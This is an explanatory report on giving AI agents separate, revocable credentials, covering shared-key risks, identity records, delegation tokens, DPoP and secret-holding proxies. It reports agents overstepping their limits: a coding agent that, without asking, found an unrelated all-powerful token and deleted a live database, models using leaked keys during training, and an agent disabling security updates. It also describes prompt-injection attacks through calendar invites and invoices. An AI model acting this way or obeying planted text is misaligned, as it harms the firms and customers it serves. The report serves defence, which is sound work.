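# Separate, revocable credentials for AI agents: key rotation, revocation scope, source-address allowlists and access logs

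## How an agent proves who it is, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a running AI system that chooses and makes calls to other systems with little human supervision. It may search a database, pay an invoice, send an email or install software, and each system it calls must accept or reject the call. The agent presents a credential, such as a secret string, a signed token or a certificate, to show the identity it is acting under. Organisations sometimes give several agents the same credential because that is the least work. If each agent has its own credential instead, the organisation can replace or cancel one without disturbing the others.

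*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Basic questions about how to identify the agents that call such tools are still open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks the public several of them, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

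The most detailed attempt at an answer is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by six engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell identity products. The engineers argue that existing internet standards, suitably combined, cover most of what is needed. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes those standards, has since adopted the text and continued it under a new name, but it is still a draft.

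### Agent, credential, issuer, gateway

Booth and colleagues define agents by their autonomy, meaning that they make decisions and act with limited supervision in pursuit of complex goals. Kasselman and colleagues give a more mechanical definition, which is more useful for credentials. They define an agent as a program that alternates between a language model and a set of tools until it meets a stopping condition. The program sends the model the instructions and the material it has gathered, and the model's output indicates which tool to call next. The program calls that tool, adds the result to the material, and repeats the process.

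The model only produces text, while the program around it holds the credential and makes the calls. The draft requires that the model have no access to the credential, because a cleverly worded document could otherwise cause the model to use or reveal it. Some agents don't meet this requirement, such as coding assistants that can open any file on a computer, including any that contain passwords.

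People who build agents mostly use "credential" for whatever the caller presents, including an API key (the secret string that many online services give to their customers' programs). NIST's *Glossary*, part of its guidelines on digital identity, reserves the word for the record that ties an identity to something its owner holds. It calls the thing held an "authenticator", a term that covers API keys. Bearer credentials work for anyone with a copy, while key-bound credentials work only with proof that the caller holds a particular private key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for key-bound credentials, describes agents today as mostly holding bearer credentials.

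Two other components are the issuer and the gateway. The issuer is the service that creates credentials and keeps the authoritative record of which are valid. The gateway sits in front of a tool or service and checks each call before allowing or refusing it. Even when one cloud company runs both, the issuer is the first to record that a credential is no longer valid, and the gateway then has to refuse calls that use it.

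The gateway handles both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which determines what that caller may do. People often confuse the two. A gateway that only authenticated callers would let a billing agent with a valid key try to install software on the firm's servers, which it has no business doing. Surapani and colleagues add a point specific to agents, that a model's decision to call a tool does not authorise the call. Something outside the model has to decide whether to allow it.

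### The path of one call

Suppose the billing agent wants to look up an unpaid invoice in an accounting service.

1. The agent presents its credential. The model produces a structured request to read a particular invoice, and the program around it sends the request over the network with the credential attached.
2. The gateway establishes whose credential it is. If the credential is an opaque string, the gateway looks it up in the issuer's records or asks the issuer about it. If it is a signed token, the gateway can verify the issuer's signature on its own, without contacting anyone.
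3. The gateway checks that the credential is still good. Expiry is the easy half, because a signed token carries its own end date. Revocation means that someone has ended the credential early, and a token signed on Monday cannot contain the news that the firm cancelled it on Tuesday. That news has to reach the gateway some other way.
4. If the service keeps a list of permitted network addresses, the gateway compares it with the address from which the call arrived.
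5. The gateway checks permission. The billing agent may read invoices; perhaps it may not change a supplier's bank details.
6. The gateway passes the call on or refuses it.
7. Either way, it writes a log entry. The minimum that Kasselman and colleagues set includes the agent's identifier, the person or system it acts for (if any), the resource, the action, the decision, the time, and a reference that links related entries.

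Steps 2 and 3 are authentication and step 5 is authorisation. The address check doesn't fit well in either category, because it is evidence of where a call came from and only indirectly of who made it. The order of the checks can also vary, and a service may check the address before the credential. A gateway that stops at the first failed check will log only that failure. If a call uses an expired key to request something the key never had permission to do, the log may show only that the key had expired.

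It matters that the checks run on every call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against systems that evaluate an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker can then keep exploiting an outdated approval.

Surapani and colleagues trace a refusal through a constructed case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The assistant reads the calendar, as the user has authorised it to do. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside email address. The assistant then proposes a call to the personnel system and another to send the email. The checkpoint refuses both because the user authorised the assistant only to read the calendar and because the request came from an untrusted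 source. It logs the refusals, which the user can review.

That checkpoint had good information about the whole task. A gateway in front of only the email service would have received a valid token and an external recipient. A credential carries little information by itself, so without more detail about where the request came from, the gateway would have had to block all outside mail or let this message through.

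### Three agents and a leaked key

Suppose a firm has three agents. The research agent searches the web and reads internal documents. The billing agent reads and pays invoices. The deployment agent installs new versions of the firm's software on its servers. At 10:00 the billing agent's key leaks, perhaps because its program writes the key into an error report that ends up on a public website.

If all three agents share that key, the firm has no good option when it discovers the theft. It can cancel the key at once, which shuts out the thief but also stops all three agents, perhaps with the deployment agent halfway through an installation. It can leave the key active while it decides what to do, but the thief keeps access in the meantime. If the issuer allows two valid keys at a time, the firm can create a second key, move the agents over one by one, and then cancel the old key, but the thief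 keeps access until the last agent has moved.

A shared key also needs every permission that any of the three agents needs, so the thief who obtained a "billing" key can also read research documents and install software. The log records every call under the same name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a way to trace each action to a particular agent, the party it was acting for and the permission it had. A key shared by three agents does not even identify which agent acted. The firm would have to guess from the timing and content of the calls which came from its own agents and which came from the thief.

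If each agent has its own key, the firm can cancel the billing key without interrupting the other two agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes the office equivalent, in which the IT department revokes the access token of an employee whose laptop is stolen and nobody else has to change anything. Billing still stops until the agent has a new key. The firm also has less of the log to search, because only calls made with the billing key since 10:00 are suspect, though these still include both the real agent's calls and the thief's.

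This assumes that the firm gave each key only the permissions its agent needs. If all three keys gave access to everything, the firm could still cancel the stolen one and keep the other two, but until it did, the thief could do as much damage as with a single shared key.

It also assumes that the firm discovers the leak, and separate keys do not by themselves speed up discovery. According to The Stack, in March 2026 a researcher running agents on a personal rented server accidentally exposed the key to the general-access model account at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000 commercially. METR received the credits free of charge, so there was no large bill to alert it, and its staff were used to odd error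 messages from the service. METR disclosed the theft on 31 August and said it had found no evidence that the attackers reached sensitive information.

### Four failures

A leaked key is only one possible failure, and the others look quite different at the gateway. Four failures matter most for judging any control on an agent's access. Surapani and colleagues also list malicious tool providers, insiders who hand out overly broad credentials, and attackers who intercept network traffic.

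**A key copied and used elsewhere.** This is the 10:00 leak. The thief uses the key from another machine, at any time. The agent may still be working normally, and nothing appears to be missing because the firm still has its own copy of the key. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports a finding by the security firm Bitsight that stolen AI keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold in criminal forums. Bitsight has a commercial interest in the subject, but the METR theft shows that the problem is real.

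**An agent can be misled by text it reads.** This is usually called prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them, so it can end up following an instruction planted in a document. The calendar invitation above is one example. The firm's billing agent might also read an invoice whose small print tells it to pay a different account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, because the planted text leads the real agent to make the call from its usual machine with its own credential.

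**An agent can exceed its task unprompted**, without any attacker. In another of the centre's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that its models used leaked API keys during training. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the computer's stored variables instead, and leaked live passwords. That account is a single anecdote and appears to rest on material from NordLayer, which sells security software. It does show that an agent that exceeds its task can itself be the source of a leaked key.

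**A compromised machine.** An intruder who controls the computer that runs the agent can copy its key, but may not need to, because the agent's program will make calls on request. If the firm runs all three of its agents on that computer, the intruder may get all three keys, even if the firm kept them separate. The intruder may also get in through a component that nobody thought important. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without much review of what the component can reach. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's access to call sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

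The simplest credential is an unchanging API key. Surapani and colleagues observe that a service receiving a call with such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised machine or an injected instruction, because the key is correct in each case.

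## What counts as one agent, and why each should have its own credential

To give each agent its own credential, a firm must first define what counts as one agent. At the end of the month, the billing agent that the accounts department sees as one thing may be ten copies of the same program running at once. Each copy deals with different members of staff, works through several invoices and starts helper agents to read the attachments. All of them may use the same language model as the research agent. The firm could issue credentials at any of these levels, and its choice determines what it can tell apart in a log and what it can stop without stopping anything else.

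### Six possible units

| One credential for each | What the operator can distinguish and cut off | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything that runs on one language model | Very little, but unrelated agents end up sharing |
| Deployed agent (a program set up for one job, such as billing) | One job, with its own owner and permissions | A record and a credential per job; parallel copies look identical |
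| Running instance (one copy of that program) | One copy on one machine | Automatic issue at every start, and a way for a new copy to prove what it is |
| Session (one continuous exchange with a user) | One conversation, such as one that contained a planted instruction | A new credential for every conversation; a long session can wander across many tasks |
| Task | One piece of work, with access that ends when the work does | Someone has to define the task in terms a gateway can check |
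| Sub-agent (a helper that another agent starts) | The helper's calls, separately from its parent's | Agents trigger the issuing, and the operator has to track who passed what to whom |

If a firm issued one credential per model, all the agents using that model would share it. A firm that discovers a fault in a model will want to find every agent that uses it, but it can do that if each agent's record names its model.

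Most people who talk about "an agent" mean the deployed agent, such as a firm's billing agent. Someone can own a deployed agent, say what it is for and decide what it may do. But a single credential for the whole deployment is a weakness if an intruder takes over one of the ten machines running the billing agent. If all ten copies use the same credential, the firm can't revoke it for the compromised copy without also stopping the other nine.

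Issuing a credential to each running copy fixes that but creates a circular problem. A new copy has to prove what it is before the issuer will give it a credential, but the credential was supposed to supply that proof. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They address it with an initial identity that does little more than authenticate the running program. The issuer grants authority for a particular action only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. In comments to NIST, the identity vendor Spruce Systems (2026) similarly proposed attaching the identity to the environment an agent runs in, much as cloud platforms do with containers (sealed-off spaces that each hold a program and what it needs). This works well as long as each environment holds one agent, since two agents in the same environment would again share an identity.

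Credentials for single tasks are the best option in theory, because a thief gets so little access, but the tasks are hard to describe precisely. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. OAuth expresses permissions as short labels such as "email.send", and Surapani and colleagues point out that such a label doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. A user who writes "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, but nobody has turned it into a list of operations that a gateway could check. A "task credential" may therefore be a fairly broad permission that expires quickly, which is still useful but less restrictive than the name suggests.

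Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only as long as a task. Surapani and colleagues favour combining a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority issued under it, though they allow that other designs may suit other settings. Under their design, the billing agent would have one lasting record for the job and a separate credential for each running copy, or for each task where the firm can define separate tasks.

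### The record and its states

The firm keeps an identity record about the agent, separate from the credential that the agent presents. Surapani and colleagues propose that the record hold a unique identifier, the owner, the operator, the creation time, the issuer, and the users, environments and tools the firm allows. They add fields that an ordinary program wouldn't need, such as the model, the memory the agent keeps, the sources it can search, its right to create sub-agents, and the point at which a human has to approve an action. The firm can change the agent's key without having to change any of these fields.

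They also propose four states for the record. Applied to the billing agent, the states would work roughly like this:

- **Registered.** The firm has entered the agent and named an owner, but the agent can't make calls yet.
- **Active.** The agent has a valid credential, and gateways accept it.
- **Suspended.** Gateways refuse the agent's calls while the firm investigates. The record and permissions stay in place, so the firm can switch the agent back on.
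- **Retired.** The agent is finished for good. The firm keeps the record, so that a log entry from last March still leads to a known agent with a known owner.

The retired state exists because people confuse revocation with deletion. A firm that deletes an agent's account to cut off access may later find an identifier in its logs that nobody can explain.

Keeping the identity record separate from the credential also helps the firm choose a response. If the billing agent's key leaks, the firm should replace the key and leave the identity active. If the agent is following a planted instruction, the firm has to suspend the identity, because the agent would keep following the instruction with a new key.

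The record can also go out of date while the credential stays the same. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Its code and key are unchanged, but it can now do far more than its approver had in mind. They recommend a fresh approval or narrower permissions whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes.

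### Copies, new models and forks

The ten month-end copies can share one identity record, since they have the same owner, purpose and permissions. They need separate credentials if the firm wants to be able to stop one without stopping the others. Any spending limit has to apply to the record as a whole, with one tally shared by all the copies. If the limit is £10,000 a day and each copy keeps its own tally, the ten copies can pay out £100,000 a day.

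Suppose the firm moves the billing agent to a newer model but keeps its name, owner, permissions and key. The gateway still accepts the agent's calls, and for administrative purposes it is the same agent. But whoever approved it based that decision on how it behaved with the old model, and the new one may treat a suspicious invoice differently. Surapani and colleagues include a change of model or instructions among the events that should trigger revocation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a design that automates this by tying a certificate to a list of the agent's model, tools and permissions, so that a change to the list can invalidate the certificate. A firm could do something similar by hand by testing the new version, recording it and issuing a new credential under the old identity. The logs would then show which version made each call.

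Self-modifying agents are a harder case because they can edit their own code, produce several altered versions of themselves, and later go back to an earlier one. Zhu and Wang start from a counterexample in which an agent with permission to spend 100 units produces two successors. A checker examines each successor separately and finds that it stays within the original permissions. But if each inherits the original grant, the two can spend 200 units together, even though neither approval was wrong on its own.

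Under their rule, the parent loses its authority when the children gain theirs, and the children divide whatever is left. If the parent has already spent 30 of its 100 units, the children's budgets *b*₁ and *b*₂ must satisfy *b*₁ + *b*₂ ≤ 100 − 30 = 70. Permissions need to be divided as carefully as money, because if one child can read sensitive data and the other can send messages outside the firm, together they can leak data without anyone having authorised it.

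In this scheme, two agents with identical code still count as separate agents. An agent that restores yesterday's version of itself receives a new identity but does not get back the budget that version spent. Otherwise, an agent could refill its budget by reinstalling itself.

Zhu and Wang, both of the company Accentrust, prove that these properties hold under a list of assumptions. They also tested a prototype on 32 prepared decisions in two set-ups, and it gave the intended answer in all 64 runs. They repeated the 32 decisions around one altered version of each of two existing self-modifying systems. This small test mainly shows that software can implement the rules. The prototype doesn't authenticate callers or check that they hold a key, so it assumes that another system has already handled credentials. Even without their system, a firm should register a fork as a new agent, with its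 own credential and a share of the old budget, and should not accept the agent's word that its successor is safe.

### An agent acting for a user

Agents often act on someone's behalf. Suppose Priya in accounts asks the billing agent to pay an invoice. If the agent logs in with Priya's password, the accounting service records that Priya paid it. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting for her.

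Under that standard, the agent can send the issuer one token that represents Priya and another that represents itself. The issuer checks both and returns a new token that names the two of them. Its central part might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
  "aud": "accounting-service",
  "scope": "invoices.pay"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field names the user, "act" (actor) names the agent making the call, and "aud" names the service the token is meant for. A sensible gateway would allow the payment only if both Priya and the billing agent are allowed to pay invoices. Because the token names both, the firm can block the agent for everyone or only when it acts for Priya.

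If the billing agent passes part of the job to an attachment reader, the "act" fields can nest, with the outer one naming the reader and the inner one naming the billing agent. Under the standard, services must base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only as history.

Such a token still doesn't show that Priya wanted this particular payment. Surapani and colleagues warn against treating proof of the user's identity as permission for whatever the agent does next. The firm could ask Priya to confirm every payment. But *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two NIST identity specialists, warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

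The same post describes consumer services as the harder case. A shop has little control over the agents its customers use, and if a customer has given an agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is working on agent authenticators tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

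### The case for separate credentials

Almost all official advice favours giving each agent its own credential. NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". According to Enterprise Security Tech, government guidance on agents also recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a separate NIST request, lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those in favour of agent identities with unique credentials. Okta sells identity management and several of the others also sell relevant products, so the number of companies in favour should carry less weight than the argument itself.

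The first benefit of separate credentials is attribution, because each log entry can be traced to one agent instead of three, unless someone has stolen a copy of the key. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas where being able to identify who acted is a core requirement.

As the leaked-key case shows, the firm can't contain one agent by revoking its credential without also stopping every other agent that shares it. Separate credentials let the firm revoke one agent's access alone, although agents that depend on it may still stall. For example, if the deployment agent waits for the research agent's report before each installation, stopping the research agent will also stop deployment.

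Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires, which is impossible when agents with different jobs share a credential. Sharing also combines permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading internal documents and sending money. Separate credentials make narrow permissions possible, but the firm still has to decide what those permissions should be. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict when it is deployed. One answer is to start the agent with very few permissions and have the issuer add one when a specific action needs it. The decision is still difficult, but the issuer has a concrete action to judge.

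This argument seems the strongest of the three. It is also the one firms can most easily fail to act on while believing they have separate credentials.

### More keys to manage, and more to leak

Three agents that each call five services need fifteen keys instead of five. An obvious worry is that more keys mean more leaks.

Giving three agents separate keys generally doesn't make a leak more likely, because a shared key also sits in three places. Suppose, for illustration, that each place has a 2% chance per year of leaking the key it holds, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, whether the three keys are the same or different, and the comparison doesn't depend on the 2% figure. But a separate key limits the damage from a leak to one agent's permissions. That advantage disappears if the firm keeps all three keys in one file and the file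 leaks. NIST observes that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

Separate credentials take work to manage, and every extra key is one that somebody can forget to cancel when a project ends. If registering an agent takes three forms and two weeks, people will also skip it and lend the agent their own key. Surapani and colleagues call the result a shadow agent, one that can use tools although the organisation has never registered it and nobody is responsible for it. Services then receive only a generic key. They propose making the approved route easier than the unapproved one, with quick registration and narrow credentials issued on request. A careful person with a list may be enough for a firm with three agents. A firm with several hundred has to issue credentials automatically, or it will probably end up with many forgotten keys.

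### PocketOS and the key in the wrong file

Another objection is that an agent with its own credential may still use somebody else's. OpenAI's models used leaked keys during training. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, left behind by people or projects that have moved on, and use them to gain more access.

The best-documented case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. Both accounts of it come from interested parties. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's version, written about 30 hours after the event, after a call to lawyers but before the data was recovered. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the version of Railway, the cloud provider that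 hosted the database.

Crane's dates suggest the incident happened on Friday 24 April. A coding agent, the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that key for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it in a single call that deleted the volume holding the live customer database, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

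Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane is the only source for the staging job, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure.

When asked why it had made the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The guess is plausible, but the "confession" in the title is poor evidence of what led to the call, because a model generated it afterwards in reply to an accusing question.

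On Saturday morning, according to Crane, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and both Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware report that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway has since made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard.

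The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful and that nothing warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab replies that this token had access to the whole account, but that narrower ones existed, limited to a workspace, a project or even one environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both can be partly right, because Railway lists tokens limited by where they can be used but, apart from OAuth for outside applications, none limited by which operations they allow. A narrower token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that site's data.

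PocketOS already had something close to separate credentials. The domain token was made for one purpose, and the coding agent wasn't supposed to use it. That separation gave no protection, because the agent could read the file containing the token and the token could do nearly anything. Revoking the coding agent's own access would not have stopped the domain token from working. An investigator who relied on the token alone would have looked for the culprit among the tools that manage domains.

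So the objection is right that separate credentials aren't enough, but it isn't a reason to share one. With one all-purpose key, the agent wouldn't have had to search. A token that could change only domains would have limited the damage to domains. Keeping the file out of the agent's reach would have prevented this call, as would binding the credential to a private key the agent couldn't use. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which leaves no token on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. His claim that an agent can't "go rogue" through it is too strong, since an agent can also misuse access its owner meant it to have.

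### How common sharing is, and where NIST's project stands

NIST says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. Its post is based on public comments and conversations with people in the industry, and gives no percentage. A reliable figure would be hard to get because the agents most likely to be running on a borrowed key are shadow agents. These are missing from an organisation's own inventory, so a manager who answers a survey can't report them.

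NIST's own project on agent identity is still "planned", according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November. Galluzzo adds that the project's concept paper, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, drew over 600 formal responses. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems, which NIST will build in its laboratories from commercially available technology. Booth and colleagues limit the initial work to agents inside an enterprise, such as office assistants, security tools and software-development agents. Outside agents from untrusted sources, such as those used by the shop's customers, would have to wait for a later round.

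NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre in charge, reports that a summary of the comments is available and that the centre now takes feedback continuously instead of by a deadline. The page uses "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI agents". It doesn't explain the change, but the likely reason is an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, though some still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

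The new wording doesn't appear to change the project's subject. The page defines SI agents in almost the same words the concept paper used for AI agents, and it doesn't require them to surpass human abilities. The concept paper keeps "AI" in its title, so a search for the project's documents should include both terms.

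## Credentials that can be copied and credentials tied to a key

If the billing agent has its own credential, a thief who copies it gets less access than a shared key would give. The thief can still use the copy if it is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has it. A copy of a key-bound credential is useless without the private key, which can be kept in a chip or a separate program where neither the model nor the thief can read it.

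### API keys

An API key is a long random string. When the firm registers its billing agent, a careful accounting service generates the string, shows it once and stores only its hash, a short value that is easy to compute from the key but infeasible to reverse. The agent sends the key itself with every call, and the service hashes what it receives and looks for a match. Someone who steals the service's database gets only the hashes and would have to guess the keys. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

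Hashing doesn't protect the agent's own copy, which is usually easier to steal. Many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey. Programs the agent starts can normally read those variables too. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, counted 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools, according to *Agent Authenticator*. Of these, 2,117 were valid.

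A thief with a copy of the key can do whatever the key permits, from any machine, until someone revokes it. An attacker who controls the agent can read the key and then use it without the agent.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* lists shared API keys and static tokens as an anti-pattern and recommends certificates or OAuth, both of which AWS sells as managed services. WSO2's *Agent credentials* gives agents an identifier and a password-like secret by default, and lists two methods based on private keys as "coming soon".

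### Signed tokens and refresh tokens

A signed token contains the agent's name and permissions, the service the token is for and an expiry time, all signed with the issuer's private key. A gateway that has the matching public key can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, found that a new signed-token protocol added 0.22 milliseconds per call compared with no authentication.

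An ordinary signed token is a bearer credential, so a thief can present it unchanged until it expires, possibly even after the firm has cancelled it. The thief can't change "invoices.read" to "invoices.pay", because that would break the signature. Theft of the issuer's signing key is much more serious, since whoever has it can forge a token for any agent.

Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen token, but an agent that works through the night then needs new ones. OAuth solves this with two tokens. The agent sends the access token to the services it calls, and sends the longer-lived refresh token only to the issuer, to get a new access token. In a sample response in the DPoP standard, the access token lasts 2,677 seconds, or about 45 minutes. A compromised accounting service could use that token for about 45 minutes at most, and couldn't renew it because it never receives the refresh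 token.

A thief who copies the refresh token from the agent's machine might keep obtaining access tokens for much longer. OAuth makes this harder if the agent has its own login credential at the issuer, because the agent must authenticate each time it uses the refresh token. The thief then needs both, which isn't much harder if the agent keeps them in the same file. A program without a login credential, such as one a user installs on a laptop, needs other protection. The issuer can tie the refresh token to a private key or replace the token at every use.

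### Certificates and workload identities

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally requires only the server to prove its identity with a certificate. Mutual TLS requires the caller to do so too. The billing agent sends a certificate containing its name and public key, and signs data from that connection with its private key. The gateway verifies the signature with the public key. The certificate isn't secret, and a thief who copies it and records the signature still can't connect as the agent, because each connection needs a new signature made with the private key.

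The same certificate can protect an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the issuer puts a hash of the agent's certificate into the token. The gateway hashes the certificate used for the connection and refuses the call if the two don't match. Many services, however, end the TLS connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming calls, and the standard doesn't specify how the load balancer should securely pass on the certificate details.

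SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs and issuing them credentials, usually short-lived ones, so that the platform that starts a program can vouch for it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, Google Cloud gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Agents don't share identities by default, developers can't create long-lived keys for them, and Google Cloud binds their access tokens to their certificates. The company states that nobody can replay such a token outside the agent's trusted environment, but this is a description of the design, not a test result.

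Some platform credentials belong to a machine rather than an agent. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* notes that any process on a Google virtual machine can obtain that machine's identity token, so all the agents on it would share that identity.

Key-bound credentials are also only as safe as the private key. If the key is in an ordinary file next to the certificate, a thief can copy both and impersonate the agent from anywhere. Secret-management software reduces the number of such files. But Sambrook and Sovio (2026) observe in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that this software typically gives the raw key to a program when a call needs it, and that someone who can read the program's memory can copy the key.

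### One call with DPoP

Where mutual TLS isn't practical, the agent can include proof that it holds the key in the request itself. The standard for this is *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), or RFC 9449. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that DPoP matters especially for agents, because their tokens typically last longer than those of human users and are more likely to pass through untrusted tools and sub-agents.

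Suppose the billing agent wants to read invoice 4471. Its program has already created a key pair and used it to sign a request to the issuer for an access token. The issuer returned a token that contains a hash of the public key. To read the invoice, the program now writes and signs a proof, which looks roughly like this (with the address shortened):

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": "(the agent's public key)"
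}
{
  "jti": "e7Qk41xZb0Lm9TsV",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "accounts.example/invoices/4471",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The first part gives the type of message, the signature method and the public key. The second contains a unique identifier, the type of request (GET means reading), the address, the time and a hash of the access token. The program sends the proof and the access token together, and the gateway makes these comparisons:

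1. It verifies the proof's signature with the public key inside the proof.
2. It compares the request type and address in the proof with those of the actual request.
3. It checks that the proof is recent, preferably to within seconds or minutes. It may also check that nobody has used the same identifier before.
4. It hashes the access token it received and compares the result with the hash in the proof.
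5. It hashes the public key in the proof and compares the result with the hash that the issuer put in the access token.

A thief who sends only a copied access token fails immediately because the request has no proof. The thief can create a new key pair and sign a well-formed proof, which will pass the first four checks but fail the fifth, because the hash of the thief's public key doesn't match the hash in the token. The thief can't change the hash in the token without invalidating the issuer's signature.

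If the thief also captures the proof, they can use the pair for a short time, but only to repeat the same type of request to the same address. A gateway that stores the identifiers of earlier proofs will reject these repeats. Fett and colleagues accept that storing them isn't always feasible, for example when several servers answer at one address and don't share stored data.

A service built only for bearer tokens will probably ignore the hash of the key and accept a stolen token without any proof. A service that supports both bearer and key-bound tokens must refuse it, but the thief can look for an older service that trusts the same issuer. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. An agent making a payment signs that it is submitting something to the payments address, but not the amount or the payee. TLS protects those in transit, so an attacker would have to change them at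 a point where the encryption ends.

An intruder who controls the agent can also sign proofs with future dates and take them to use on another machine. The standard gives the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on a different machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. Each proof contains a hash of the access token, so the prepared proofs stop working when that token expires. A gateway can shorten the time they work by requiring every proof to include a recent unpredictable value that the gateway supplied.

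Even when all of this works, DPoP only establishes that the caller has the right key. *AI Identity* notes that DPoP does not establish which actions the token authorises.

### Secrets that a proxy adds

Many services accept only an API key, and the firm can't make them adopt DPoP. But the firm can keep the key away from the agent by giving it to a proxy instead, a separate program that relays the agent's calls. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a credential. The proxy checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the reply. Anthropic describes this arrangement in its documentation as an option for users of its coding agent who need extra security.

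*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare setting in which a proxy runs beside each agent and holds all its keys. The design followed an audit that found credentials scattered through start-up scripts, settings files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The proxy limits how often the agent can make calls, where the calls can go and how much data each can carry. An intruder who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't read the keys.

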